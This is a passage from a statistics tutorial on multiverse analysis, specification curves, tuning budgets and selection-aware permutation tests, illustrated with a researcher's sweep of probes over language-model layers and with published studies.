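The upper panel always rises from left to right because the researcher sorted the results, so even pure noise would produce a rising curve. The informative features are how much of the curve lies on one side of the no-effect line and how steep it is.

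The lower panel is often more useful. Dots scattered evenly along a row mean the option made little difference, while dots bunched at one end mean it mattered. Here four of the top five settings standardise the activations, and all five use layers 7 to 10. The nine lowest scores all come from the first four layers. A reader who thinks standardising is a mistake can see that the best score without it is 0.57.

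*Specification curve analysis* (2020), the published version of the method, applies it to three findings from two papers. One paper is about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names, and the other is about hurricanes with female and male names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

### Settings that nobody ran

A multiverse analysis covers every setting that the researcher could defensibly have tried, not only those she did try, as in the probe table. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and demonstrated the method on one of the two menstrual-cycle papers that Gelman and Loken discuss, the one that compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. That menstrual-cycle paper had reported that fertility affected both religiosity and political attitudes in opposite directions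 for single women and women in relationships.

Steegen and colleagues listed five ways to define the fertile days, three ways to estimate when the next period would start, three ways to decide who counts as single, three rules about irregular cycles and two rules about women who were unsure of their dates. Where possible, they took these options from the original researchers' other papers, so that those researchers would have little reason to object. The options make 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations, but 60 were inconsistent because they measured cycle length one way to exclude women and another way to date their cycles. That left 210 settings for the second of the original paper's two studies. The first study had collected less information and allowed 120.

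In the first study, the published p-value for religiosity was 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 settings gave p < 0.05. In the second study, the published p-value was 0.004, and 88 of the 210 settings gave p < 0.05.

For social attitudes in the second study, the effect was significant in about half the settings, and most of the disagreement came from how one questionnaire answer was classified, "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was significant in nearly every setting that counted women who gave this answer as single and in none that counted them as in a relationship. Steegen and colleagues take this as a reason to fix the questionnaire. Reanalysis cannot replace an unambiguous answer, which would have cut the number of settings from 210 to 70.

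Fixing one setting in advance wouldn't have exposed any of this. Pre-registration stops a researcher from choosing a setting based on its result, but the registered setting can still be arbitrary.

### How the set of settings changes the picture

A multiverse analysis reduces the researcher's freedom to choose a single setting, but she still chooses which settings to include. The table below shows how the probe researcher could change her summary without changing any scores. Scores of 0.57 or more are at least about two standard deviations above guessing.

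| Settings included | Number | Lowest | Median | Share at 0.57 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 10% |
| Only layers 7–11, without component removal | 15 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 33% |
| All, plus three near-copies of standardising | 84 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 20% |
| All except layers 1–3, where the runs failed | 36 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 14% |

She could defend the trimmed set by arguing that early layers mostly handle spelling and grammar. She could create the padded set by slightly varying the constant that prevents division by zero when standardising, which adds 36 settings but no information. A critic could pad the set for the opposite effect, using settings that had no chance of working. The best score is still 0.60 in every row.

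The case in the last row can arise without any motive. Failed runs change the mix of settings whenever they are concentrated in certain options, as they were in Mahale's circuit study. A disclosure should therefore give the number of failures for each option, not only the total.

Two groups can disagree in good faith about which analyses belong in the set. Orben and Przybylski used a specification curve on three large datasets and concluded that digital technology has at most a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their analytical choices, ran their own specification curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

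In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) usefully suggest including a setting if the researcher could defend it to reviewers as the only one she had run. They apply this test to combinations as well as single options, since two options that are reasonable separately can be unreasonable together. For example, a strict rule for removing outliers may leave a small sample with too little data for a complex model. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* proposes asking other people to supply the settings, so that the person with a stake in the result doesn't control the list.

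Even when the set of settings is fair, the number that agree doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, discuss an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume the most common result is the most likely to be right. Some settings may be much better than others, and all of them use the same data.

The effect of sharing data is easy to calculate. If each of $K$ scores has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has standard deviation

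$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}.$$

The 48 probe scores average just under 0.54. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, that average is only about 1.5 standard deviations above guessing, compared with more than seven if the scores were independent. At that correlation, the standard deviation of the average can't fall below 0.025 however many settings she runs, so she would need more inputs to lower it much.

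### When settings answer different questions

Rohrer and colleagues object more fundamentally to drawing conclusions from a multiverse, because its settings may have different estimands, the quantities that analyses are meant to estimate. If they do, there is no reason to expect the same answer from them, and the spread of results mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the question. Rohrer and colleagues cite a set of multiverse analyses in political science that found very large variability. When a critic reanalysed them with one clearly stated estimand, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the spread.

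The settings in the probe sweep don't all test the same claim. A low score at layer 1 is not evidence against the claim that layer 9 carries the concept, so the median score across layers doesn't test that claim. Removing the top principal components also changes the question from whether a probe can read the concept at all to whether it can do so without the directions along which activations vary most.

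The remedy is to state the estimand first and include only the settings that target it. For the claim about layer 9, that leaves three scores (0.56, 0.57 and 0.60), two of which come from nearly the same analysis. If she isn't sure whether two settings target the same estimand, she can report them as separate multiverses, although Rohrer and colleagues point out that this means more work for everyone.

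Her robustness check should use a narrow set of settings, but she still has to keep the other 45 in the record. She found layer 9 by looking at all 48 scores, so a null distribution that repeats her search has to include all of them, even if the settings estimate different things.

Rohrer and colleagues would probably be less interested in the correction. They consider it an advantage that the multiverse needs no record of which analyses someone ran, and they think pursuing a "correct" p-value distracts from more useful scientific goals. The first point helps someone criticising another group's paper, where no record exists. The second is harder to accept for the probe, because it is still unclear whether there is anything to explain, and the researcher can use a log to help find out.

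They still consider the multiverse valuable for criticism, for teaching, and as a reminder that any analysis could have gone differently. For criticism, they also accept mixing estimands, provided a researcher might plausibly have tried them all.

### Reporting the tuning budget

Machine-learning researchers usually try many settings for a different reason. They tune hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, to get the best model. This practice is generally accepted, but it makes a comparison unfair when one model has been tuned much more than the other.

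Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2019 that papers report the expected best validation score for each number of trials, where validation data are the data used for tuning. The best of $n$ random trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them are. So if $\hat F(v)$ is the share of completed trials that scored at most $v$, and $\hat F(v^-)$ is the share that scored below $v$, the estimate is

$$\hat E_n = \sum_v v\left[\hat F(v)^n - \hat F(v^-)^n\right].$$

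This needs no extra training runs, since it reuses the scores from the search. For the probe table, it gives 0.539 for one setting drawn at random, 0.565 for the best of five and 0.574 for the best of ten. The first five tries account for about half the gap between the average setting and the published 0.60.

For 48 draws the formula gives 0.592, less than the 0.60 she found, because the same setting can be drawn more than once and about a third of the time 48 draws miss the best one. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimator is biased, found that it tends to underestimate, and derived an unbiased alternative.

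The number of settings tried can change which model scores higher. Dodge and colleagues tuned two classifiers on a movie-review task with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and a convolutional neural network did with more. They also estimated how much tuning had gone into a published question-answering model, which its paper hadn't reported. The expected score matched the published one only after 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics processor.

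A budget curve measures how much tuning improves the best score, but it can't establish that an effect exists, because the best score on shuffled labels would also rise with the number of trials.

### Sweeps too large to run in full

Some choices, like the learning rate, are continuous, so no one can run every setting. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) ran a sample of settings and fitted a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They chose the runs expected to most reduce the total uncertainty across the space, whereas ordinary tuning spends most of its runs near the best score so far.

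They used it on a dispute over two standard algorithms for training neural networks, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. On one image-recognition task, SGD did better across a wide middle range of learning rates and Adam did better at the extremes, though the prediction for very high rates was uncertain. So researchers who fixed different learning rates could have reached opposite conclusions.

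In their second study, Bell and colleagues tested whether training on larger batches of examples makes a network worse on new data. They discarded more than half of the 224 runs: 9 that failed to converge and another 115 that never reached 99% accuracy on their training data. This is defensible, because a network that hasn't learned its training data is a poor test of how well learning carries over. But it means their finding, that accuracy holds up if the learning rate rises with the batch size, applies only to runs that trained successfully.

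On one of the three datasets, 22 networks passed the filter's 99% threshold, but none scored above 1% on new data. Bell and colleagues think those failures are probably why the choice of dataset had a much larger effect than any other factor in their final analysis. They published the counts, so readers can assess this explanation.

If the researcher used a surrogate model, readers also need to know which scores were measured and which the surrogate predicted. The boundaries of the space of settings are a choice too. Bell and colleagues concede this, but argue that declaring a range is more principled than picking particular points, and that it shows which choices the researcher thought relevant.

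### What checklists ask for

Dodge and colleagues also wrote a reporting checklist, building on one that NeurIPS required with every submission in 2019. For any tuned model, researchers using it report the range of each hyperparameter, the number of trials, how they chose the values to try, the criterion for picking the best configuration, the configuration picked, and the expected score or another summary of how scores varied.

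They then checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. None reported everything on the list.

| Item | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| How the data were split | 92% |
| Best hyperparameter values | 74% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Spread of scores | 10% |
| Range searched | 8% |

Most papers reported the best setting, but very few gave enough information to work out which alternatives it had been compared with. These papers are eight years old, so the percentages describe past practice, but the probe researcher's one-line description would have been typical of them.

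Completing the checklist would disclose most of what that line leaves out, including the other 47 settings. But the checklist has no item for failed runs, settings the researcher tried by hand before the official search, or choices inherited from earlier papers. The procedure in Short and colleagues' 2026 guide records more of the reasoning behind the choices. A researcher following it identifies the defensible options from the literature, experts or crowdsourcing, then decides which combinations are defensible and which are interchangeable. She registers the final set and how she arrived at it before computing any results.

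## Building a null distribution that repeats the search

Because the probe researcher recorded all 48 of her settings, she can compute a selection-aware null to find out how often a search like hers would reach 0.60 if the activations carried no information about the concept.

### The algorithm

She first writes her whole analysis as one fixed procedure, $A$, which takes labelled data and returns a single number. Her $A$ fits a probe at each of the 48 settings, scores each probe on the held-out inputs, and returns the highest accuracy. The rule that picks the winner is therefore part of $A$, along with every other step that uses the labels. The test then goes as follows:

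1. Freeze $A$ and choose the number of shuffles, $B$.
2. Compute $T = A(\text{data})$ with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels once, and give the same shuffled labels to every setting.
4. Rerun every step that reads labels, and keep the winner's score, $T_b$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $B$ of these scores.
6. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

The winner in step 4 is whichever setting does best on that shuffle. It might be layer 3 with centred activations on one shuffle and layer 12 with the top components removed on the next. If she recorded the score of standardised layer 9 every time, she would get the fixed-pipeline null instead.

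The easiest mistake to make in code is to put the shuffle inside the loop over settings. It belongs outside:

```
for b in range(999):
    shuffled = shuffle(labels)        # once per pass
    scores[b] = [fit_and_score(s, shuffled) for s in settings]
best = scores.max(axis=1)
```

Here `shuffle` rearranges the training labels among the training examples and the held-out labels among the held-out examples, so each set keeps its mix of yes and no. (Data with groups or pairs need a more careful choice of what to shuffle.)

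### Why the p-value is valid

The proof assumes exchangeability. For the probe, this means that if the activations carry no information about the concept, the labelling she has was exactly as likely as any shuffled version of it.

1. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labelling is one more random draw from the pool of arrangements that the shuffles come from. The real dataset and the $B$ shuffled ones are then $B+1$ draws from the same pool.
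2. She applies the same $A$ to all of them, so the scores $T, T_1, \dots, T_B$ are interchangeable too.
3. From here the argument is the same as for a single setting. If there are no ties, $T$ is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ ranks. With 999 shuffles, $p \le 0.05$ means being in the top 50 of 1,000, which happens 5% of the time.

Ties make the test slightly stricter, because the formula counts a shuffled score equal to $T$ against her.

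These steps don't depend on what $A$ does. It could search 48 settings or 48 million, and the p-value would still be valid as long as she ran the same search on every shuffled dataset. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) states this result as a formal proposition for studies that record many measurements per person. The proposition also covers procedures with random parts, provided the analyst handles the randomness the same way on real and shuffled data.

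The fixed-pipeline null fails at step 2. The researcher picked standardised layer 9 because it suited the real labels, then scored it on those same labels. On a shuffled dataset, she would still be scoring the setting she had picked to suit the real labels. This gives the real score an advantage that none of the shuffled scores share, so it ranks near the top too often.

The proof also requires that she froze $A$ before the final test. If she had tried a fancier probe last month, disliked the result and dropped it, the shuffled runs would not include that decision. Alve states that the method can't correct for choices made while developing the procedure, and that only pre-registration or new data can.

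### The probe with 999 shuffles

In the researcher's first test of the winning setting, 2 of 999 shuffles reached 0.60. She now draws 999 new shuffles and runs all 48 settings on each. These counts are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Comparison | Shuffles that reached 0.60 | p |
|---|---|---|
| Winning setting alone | 3 of 999 | 0.004 |
| Best of 48 settings | 61 of 999 | 0.062 |
| Winning setting, Bonferroni correction | | 48 × 0.004 = 0.192 |

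The change from 2 to 3 in the first row is random variation between shuffles, but the increase from 3 to 61 is due to the search. A result that looked like a 1-in-250 event happens in about one search in sixteen when there is nothing to find, so it no longer passes the conventional threshold.

Bonferroni's correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. It is valid however the tests are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. But it doesn't use the correlation, so if all 48 settings were copies of one another, it would still multiply by 48 even though she had effectively run one test. Holm's method, a common refinement, doesn't help here because it multiplies the smallest p-value by the same number.

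Her null distribution accounts for the correlation because all 48 settings share each shuffle. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so if layers 8 and 9 have nearly the same activations, probes trained on the same shuffled labels will make nearly the same predictions at both. A shuffle that gives one layer a high score by chance will then give the other a high score too. Chance would have the same effect in the real data, where all 48 settings use one set of labels. If she shuffled separately for each setting, the 48 scores would be independent and their maximum would usually be too high. In the example, p would rise to about $1 - 0.996^{48}$, or 0.175, nearly as large as the Bonferroni figure.

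We can also work backwards from 0.062 to estimate how much searching she did. About 16 independent settings, each with p = 0.004, would give the same result. She tried 48 settings, and each added some chance of a lucky score, but most of that added chance overlapped with the chances from other settings.

The 0.062 is an estimate based on 61 hits in 999 shuffles, and the p-value from an unlimited number of shuffles is probably between 0.048 and 0.078. More shuffles would narrow that range, but she should decide how many to run before she looks at the result, because adding shuffles until p falls below 0.05 would be another way of choosing the analysis by its result.

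### From Westfall and Young to the reality check

Westfall and Young described this kind of correction in 1993. They worked with p-values instead of raw scores. Suppose a researcher runs $m$ tests and gets $p_1, \dots, p_m$. The adjusted p-value for test $i$ is

$$\tilde p_i = P\left(\min_{1 \le j \le m} P_j \le p_i \,\middle|\, \text{every null hypothesis is true}\right),$$

where $P_j$ is the p-value that test $j$ would give on data with no effects. In words, it is the chance that the smallest p-value in the whole set would be at least as small as $p_i$ if nothing were there. Shuffling gives an estimate of that chance. The version based on the smallest p-value is called minP, and the version based on the largest test statistic, which the probe researcher used, is called maxT.

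Economists faced a similar problem with forecasts. An analyst who tries hundreds of trading rules on one stock market's history will find some that would have made money. Shuffling the history would break the dependence between days, and there is usually no second history to test on. In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, White (2000) built a test for such searches, with the null hypothesis that even the best model predicts no better than a chosen benchmark.

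Let $\bar f_k$ be the average amount by which model $k$ beats the benchmark over $n$ periods. The statistic is the largest of these advantages,

$$V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar f_k.$$

The analyst then builds artificial histories by drawing stretches of the real one with replacement, a form of the bootstrap. On each artificial history she computes

$$V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar f_k^* - \bar f_k),$$

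where $\bar f_k^*$ is model $k$'s advantage on that history. Subtracting $\bar f_k$ removes whatever advantage the model had in the real data, which imposes the null hypothesis. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which $V^*$ is at least $V$. All the models face the same artificial history each time, for the same reason that the probe settings share a shuffle. White's guarantee is weaker than the one for shuffling, since it holds only approximately and for long histories.

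Ecologists often compare many models of, say, a reindeer population using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion ranks the models but doesn't establish that any of them is useful. Wheatcroft (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology*, cites a survey of 119 papers that ranked models this way, of which only 55 reported how well the models fit in absolute terms. Wheatcroft points out that if only the top-ranked model is tested, a model that ranked first by luck will tend to pass by the same luck. He instead shuffles the outcomes, repeats the whole ranking, and compares the best score from the real data with the best scores from the shuffled data. He recommends doing this before choosing a model.

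### When settings have different scales

Taking the maximum across settings is fair only if each setting has about the same chance of producing it. The probe researcher can use raw accuracy because she scored every setting on the same 200 inputs. Raw accuracy would not be a fair score if one of two settings filtered out ambiguous sentences and left only 50 inputs.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
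| Held-out inputs | 200 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation by chance | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| p-value alone | 0.003 | 0.032 |

Setting B has the higher accuracy, but setting A's accuracy is less likely to arise by chance. MaxT on raw accuracy selects B's 0.64 and gives a p-value of about 0.03, because B reaches 0.64 by chance that often and A almost never does. MinP selects A and gives a p-value of about 0.004 if the two settings are independent. Both tests are valid, but with raw maxT the noisiest setting determines the significance threshold, so the test can miss a real effect in a precise setting.

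Differences like this do occur between the layers of a language model. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* measured the width of the shuffled null at each layer. In dense models, the kind that use all their parameters for every token, the null grew wider with depth, while in a GPT-OSS model it grew narrower. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) traces both patterns to the shape of the activations. The null was wide where the activations varied along only a few directions and narrow where they varied evenly in all of them, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.98. A researcher who scanned those layers with a raw maximum would give the widest ones most of the influence. (The study drew separate shuffles for each layer, which is fine for judging layers one at a time but would not give the right null for the best layer.)

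The researcher can compute minP from the shuffles she already has. She makes a table of scores with one column per setting and one row per labelling, including the real one. She replaces each score with its p-value, which is the share of scores in that column that are at least as high. She then takes the smallest p-value in each row and counts how many rows have a minimum at least as small as the real row's.

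A compromise is to standardise each column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then use maxT. This removes differences in scale but not in shape, so a setting whose chance scores are occasionally very high will still dominate the maximum.

### Testing the median of a specification curve

The same table of shuffled scores also supports a joint test of all the settings. Simonsohn and colleagues, who proposed the specification curve, rerun every setting on each shuffled dataset and compare the real median with the shuffled medians. For the probe sweep, this would test whether the median of 0.54 is higher than a sweep on shuffled labels usually gives, regardless of which setting won.

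Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, object that a median is sensitive to bad settings. They imagine 99 analyses that are unsuited to the data and find nothing, and one sound analysis that finds a real and very strong effect. The median is zero, so the joint test misses the effect, while minP would probably detect it. The probe sweep is a milder case, because the early layers would lower the median if the concept were present only in the later layers.

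The opposite can happen when the effect is small but present in every setting. No single setting's result may be significant after correcting for the search, yet the median may be clearly higher than chance if the settings aren't too strongly correlated. The median also suits a robustness check better, because there all the settings are supposed to estimate the same thing.

The researcher reported a maximum, so she should test the maximum. If she computed p-values for both the maximum and the median and reported the smaller one, she would be adding another search. She could repeat that search in each shuffle by treating the two statistics as columns in a minP table, but it is simpler to choose one statistic beforehand.

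### Forty-eight analyses of one surgical dataset

Mandl and colleagues tried minP on records of 3,163 brain operations from a Munich hospital to test whether the oxygen pressure in a patient's blood during surgery is related to complications afterwards. Doctors can't measure this pressure continuously, so a model had to predict it from other readings. The analysts could drop missing values or fill them in, use either of two prediction models, tune the model or keep its default settings, and summarise the pressure during each operation by its mean or median. They could then relate the pressure to complications in three ways, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 possible analyses.

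To measure false positives, they replaced the real complications with coin flips and ran all 48 analyses 1,000 times for each of six sample sizes. Without correction, at least one analysis was significant in about 70% of the datasets with 100 operations and 76% of those with 3,000. If the analyses had been independent, the rate would have been 91%, so the 48 behaved like roughly 23 to 28 independent ones. The minP correction kept the rate at 5% for every sample size. The Bonferroni correction kept it below 5% throughout, so it was stricter than necessary.

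Mandl and colleagues then analyzed the real complications. In larger samples every p-value was close to zero, so no correction could have made a difference. In random subsets of 50 to 300 operations, the uncorrected tests gave the largest number of significant results, minP gave fewer, and Bonferroni gave the fewest. The paper reports these results as shares of the 48 analyses and doesn't give raw and adjusted p-values for any single analysis. The researchers had medical reasons to expect a real relationship but no way to confirm it, so the extra significant results that minP gave over Bonferroni are probably true findings.

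Mathews and colleagues reported that women who ate more breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to have boys, with p = 0.0034. Young and colleagues noticed that the study had also tested many other foods, of which cereal had the strongest result. When they shuffled the babies' sexes and repeated all the tests, at least one food had a p-value that small about 28% of the time. Correcting for the search raised the p-value from 0.0034 to 0.28, about what nearly 100 independent tests would produce.

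Mandl and colleagues present the correction as an alternative to choosing an analysis on one part of the data and testing it on another. Both approaches have less power to detect real effects than a single analysis of all the data, and Mandl and colleagues do not settle which loses more.

### What the search does to interpretability scores

Studies of language models suggest how much scanning layers raises the score a probe must beat. Many of them score probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a medical question was correct. With shuffled labels, the probes averaged 0.488 over all layers, but for the best layer of each model in each of four writing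 styles, the shuffled-label scores ranged from 0.497 to 0.622.

With the real labels, the scores were between 0.710 and 0.770. If these are also best-layer scores, they should be compared with the 0.622 and the scores near it, which the study lists in a table, although its text describes the shuffled scores as near chance. The real scores are still higher. A probe that scored 0.60 would fall below the 0.622, even though it would look well above the average of 0.488.

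In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) took pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and looked for a direction in a small model's activations that separates the true sentence from the false one. He tried 29 layers and reported the best layer's AUROC. To build the null distribution, he randomly swapped the true and false labels within each pair, searched all the layers again and kept the best AUROC, repeating this 200 times. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the best AUROC averaged 0.588 across the shuffles and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of them. With the real labels, it was 0.938, so the search over layers can't explain the result.

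A search over metrics and cutoffs can matter just as much. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examines 192 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Gemma 4 31B. Four heads had stood out in an ablation experiment, and all four were among the 38 heads that scored highest for copying text. The p-value for this overlap was 0.0013 with the metric and cutoff fixed, but rose to 0.0133 when each shuffle repeated the search over three metrics and three cutoffs.

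That is a tenfold increase from a search with only nine combinations, but the result remains significant. How reassuring this is depends on whether nine is a fair count. The three cutoffs were 30, 38 and 50 heads, and the paper's sensitivity check shows that a stricter cutoff would have weakened the result, since only two of the four heads make the top 25, which gives p = 0.083.

### Simulations that compare the two nulls

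Alve's study simulates the mistake. It generates data for 40 people with no real effect, lets an analyst choose among several pipelines, and tests the chosen one against both kinds of null distribution at the 5% level.

| Candidates | False positives, fixed-pipeline null | False positives, selection-aware null |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

The two tests agree when there is only one candidate, because there is nothing to choose. With eight candidates, the fixed-pipeline test gives nearly five times as many false positives as it should.

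Each row uses only 25 to 30 simulated datasets. The rates in the last row match 6 rejections and 1 rejection out of 25, which give 95% intervals of 9% to 45% and 0.1% to 20%. Both tests used the same datasets, so a paired comparison is fairer. But even if the one rejection was among the six, the tests disagreed on only five datasets, and five disagreements would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

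Alve also doesn't say which scores he used to choose the winner in this simulation. In his analyses of real data, he chooses candidates by their AUROC on validation participants within the training data. If he chose the simulation's winner by the best reported score, a rate of 24% is unsurprising, since eight independent candidates would give 34%. If he used separate validation participants, selection should have barely inflated the reported score, and the 24% would need another explanation.

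Larger simulations support the general conclusion much more strongly. Mandl and colleagues' 1,000 datasets per sample size are better evidence than Alve's 25. *A study of pre-validation* (2008) examined a two-stage analysis, in which the researcher builds a predictor and then tests it in a second model. It used 1,000 simulations per scenario, with 500 shuffles in each, and found that the standard formula could mislead and that a permutation test repeating both stages was much more robust.

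The results differed between Alve's two real datasets. The first contained wrist activity-monitor data from 55 people, 23 of whom had depression. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.928, which none of 201 shuffles matched (p = 0.005). Five of the patients had been in hospital, where ward routine might have affected their movements. When Alve excluded them and built a new null distribution for the smaller dataset, the result was similar (AUROC 0.927, p = 0.009). The second dataset contained smartphone data from 38 students, 7 of whom had signs of depression. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.636, which 9 of 57 shuffles matched or exceeded (p = 0.17), and it identified only one of the 7 students.

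Both headline p-values come from a single pipeline that Alve specified in advance, so neither tests the selection-aware method. He compared the two nulls on real data only for the activity monitors, using 23 shuffles. No shuffled score came near 0.928 under either null, so both tests gave p = 1/24, or 0.042, the smallest value that 23 shuffles allow.

The average shuffled score rose from 0.502 to 0.564 when Alve repeated the search. This is odd because the search used validation participants and should not have favoured the reported score. Alve suspects that combining scores from different types of model may have created some of the difference, and he says the finding needs at least 999 shuffles to confirm.

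### Steps that stay outside by mistake

Any step that uses the labels has to be inside $A$, but other steps can stay outside. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) applies this rule to a classifier trained on a language model's activations. When the researchers chose the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) from the data, they repeated that choice in all 1,000 shuffles. They did not redo the standardisation of the activations for each shuffle when the regularisation strength was fixed, because standardising doesn't use labels. The probe researcher can do the same with her four preprocessing options.

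Label-dependent steps aren't always obvious. Alve's analysis divides people into five groups, or folds, and scores each fold with a classifier trained on the other four. As many researchers do, he used the labels to stratify the folds, so that each had about the same proportion of people with depression. In an early version, he kept those folds when he shuffled the labels. The shuffled scores then averaged 0.471 instead of about 0.5, which made the real score look more impressive than it was. When he built new folds for every shuffle, the average rose to between 0.49 and 0.50 (the paper gives both figures).

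A likely reason is that folds balanced on the real labels are unbalanced on the shuffled ones. If one fold contains many positives, the other four contain few, so a classifier trained on those four gives everyone in the remaining fold a low score. When the analyst pools the folds, positives therefore score slightly lower than negatives on average. A null that averages noticeably below chance is a useful warning sign, but an average of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that nothing has leaked.

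A permutation test can also leave out the final selection. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Predicts Parkinson's Disease Severity Using Motion-Corrected QSM MRI*, Andrade (2026) predicted symptom severity in 28 people from brain scans. She tried four types of model on each of 13 sets of input features, 52 combinations in all. For each feature set, she took the model with the best held-out score and reran its entire pipeline, including the tuning, on 200 shuffles. This is more thorough than most permutation tests, but she chose the best of the four models using the same held-out scores that she reports, and the shuffles did not repeat that choice or the creation of the cross-validation folds.

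All 13 of her p-values are below 0.05, but some would probably exceed it if the null included the choice of model. The weakest feature set, which used only clinical information, explained 2.3% of the variance and had p = 0.0498. Correcting for four independent tries would raise that to about 0.18.

A correction estimated from data can also add variation that the null distribution misses. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. He trained probes to separate the suspect questions from a reference set, then subtracted an estimate of how separable the two sets would be anyway, given their differences in wording. He treated that estimate as exact when he built the null distribution. But when he recomputed the estimate with different random splits, its spread was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. Including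 this variation raised his only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and he withdrew the claim of a detection.

### Cost and the smallest possible p-value

The selection-aware test runs the full sweep once on the real labels and once for each shuffle. For the probe researcher, that is 48,000 probe fits, compared with 1,000 for the fixed-pipeline test. She doesn't have to repeat the most compute-intensive step, running sentences through the language model, because shuffling labels doesn't change activations. If each fit takes a tenth of a second, the whole test takes 80 minutes.

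She could make it faster with a ridge probe, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Braun uses this kind of probe because its predictions are a fixed linear function of the labels. If $X$ holds the training activations, $X_0$ the held-out ones and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, the predictions are

$$\hat y = Hy, \qquad H = X_0 (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ does not depend on the labels, so she can compute it once per setting. Refitting the ridge probe on shuffled labels then takes a single multiplication, whereas a logistic probe needs a fresh fit every time. She would have to use the ridge probe on the real labels too, since the test is valid only if both runs use the same procedure.

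With $B$ shuffles, the formula can't give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$. Mandl (2025), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom in applications, methodological research, and teaching*, divides the count by $B$ in the formula for minP, which allows a p-value of zero. A best-of-many score needs the added 1s that Phipson and Smyth recommend as much as a single test does.

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Vicidomini reports p = 0.005 for all three of his datasets, although their real scores were 0.938, 0.792 and 0.638. A p-value at this minimum is therefore a poor measure of how strong a result is.

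With maxT, the smallest possible adjusted p-value after $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$ however many settings there are, so 19 shuffles are enough in principle to reach 0.05. Bonferroni multiplies this minimum by the number of settings, so with 48 settings the researcher would need at least 959 shuffles before any result could reach 0.05.

The minP method has a similar problem that is easier to overlook. With 48 unrelated settings and 999 shuffles, about 47 of the 1,000 rows in the table will have the top score in at least one column. These rows all tie for the smallest possible minimum p-value, so the adjusted p-value can't be much below 0.047, however strong the real result is. With 199 shuffles, the limit is about 0.21. The limit is lower when the settings are correlated, but a researcher with few shuffles and many settings would do better to standardise the scores and use maxT.

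Andrade says she did not correct her p-values for multiple comparisons partly because 200 shuffles give limited resolution. That would have ruled out a Bonferroni correction, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/201, becomes 0.26 when multiplied by the 52 combinations. But if she had run all 52 combinations on the same 200 shuffles and kept the best standardised score from each shuffle, the smallest possible p-value would still have been 0.005. This would have taken 10,400 runs of the pipeline instead of 2,600.

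## Deciding what to shuffle

The probe researcher shuffled her yes/no labels, so her p-value of 0.062 applies only to the hypothesis that the activations carry no information about the labels. If she collected more sentences and convincingly rejected that hypothesis, she would know that a probe can tell past events from others, but not that the model learned anything about past events during training. Words like "yesterday" and "walked" are in the input, and traces of them would reach layer 9 even if every weight were random.

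To test a stronger claim, she has to randomise something else.

| What the researcher randomises | What a rejection rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The activations are unrelated to the labels. | The information may come straight from the input words, and the model may never use it. |
| Pairings between two systems | The systems represent the same item no more alike than two different items. | Both may track something shallow, such as sentence length. |
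| One arbitrary label per word (a control task) | The probe does as well on any labelling of the words. | The words may still supply the information without help from the network. |
| The direction a probe uses | Any direction would separate the examples equally well. | The chosen direction may track some other difference between them. |
| The coordinate axes, by random rotation | Individual neurons have no special role in the result. | The role may have nothing to do with the proposed concept. |
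| Weights in some layers | The untouched layers explain the result by themselves. | Later layers may ignore the information. |
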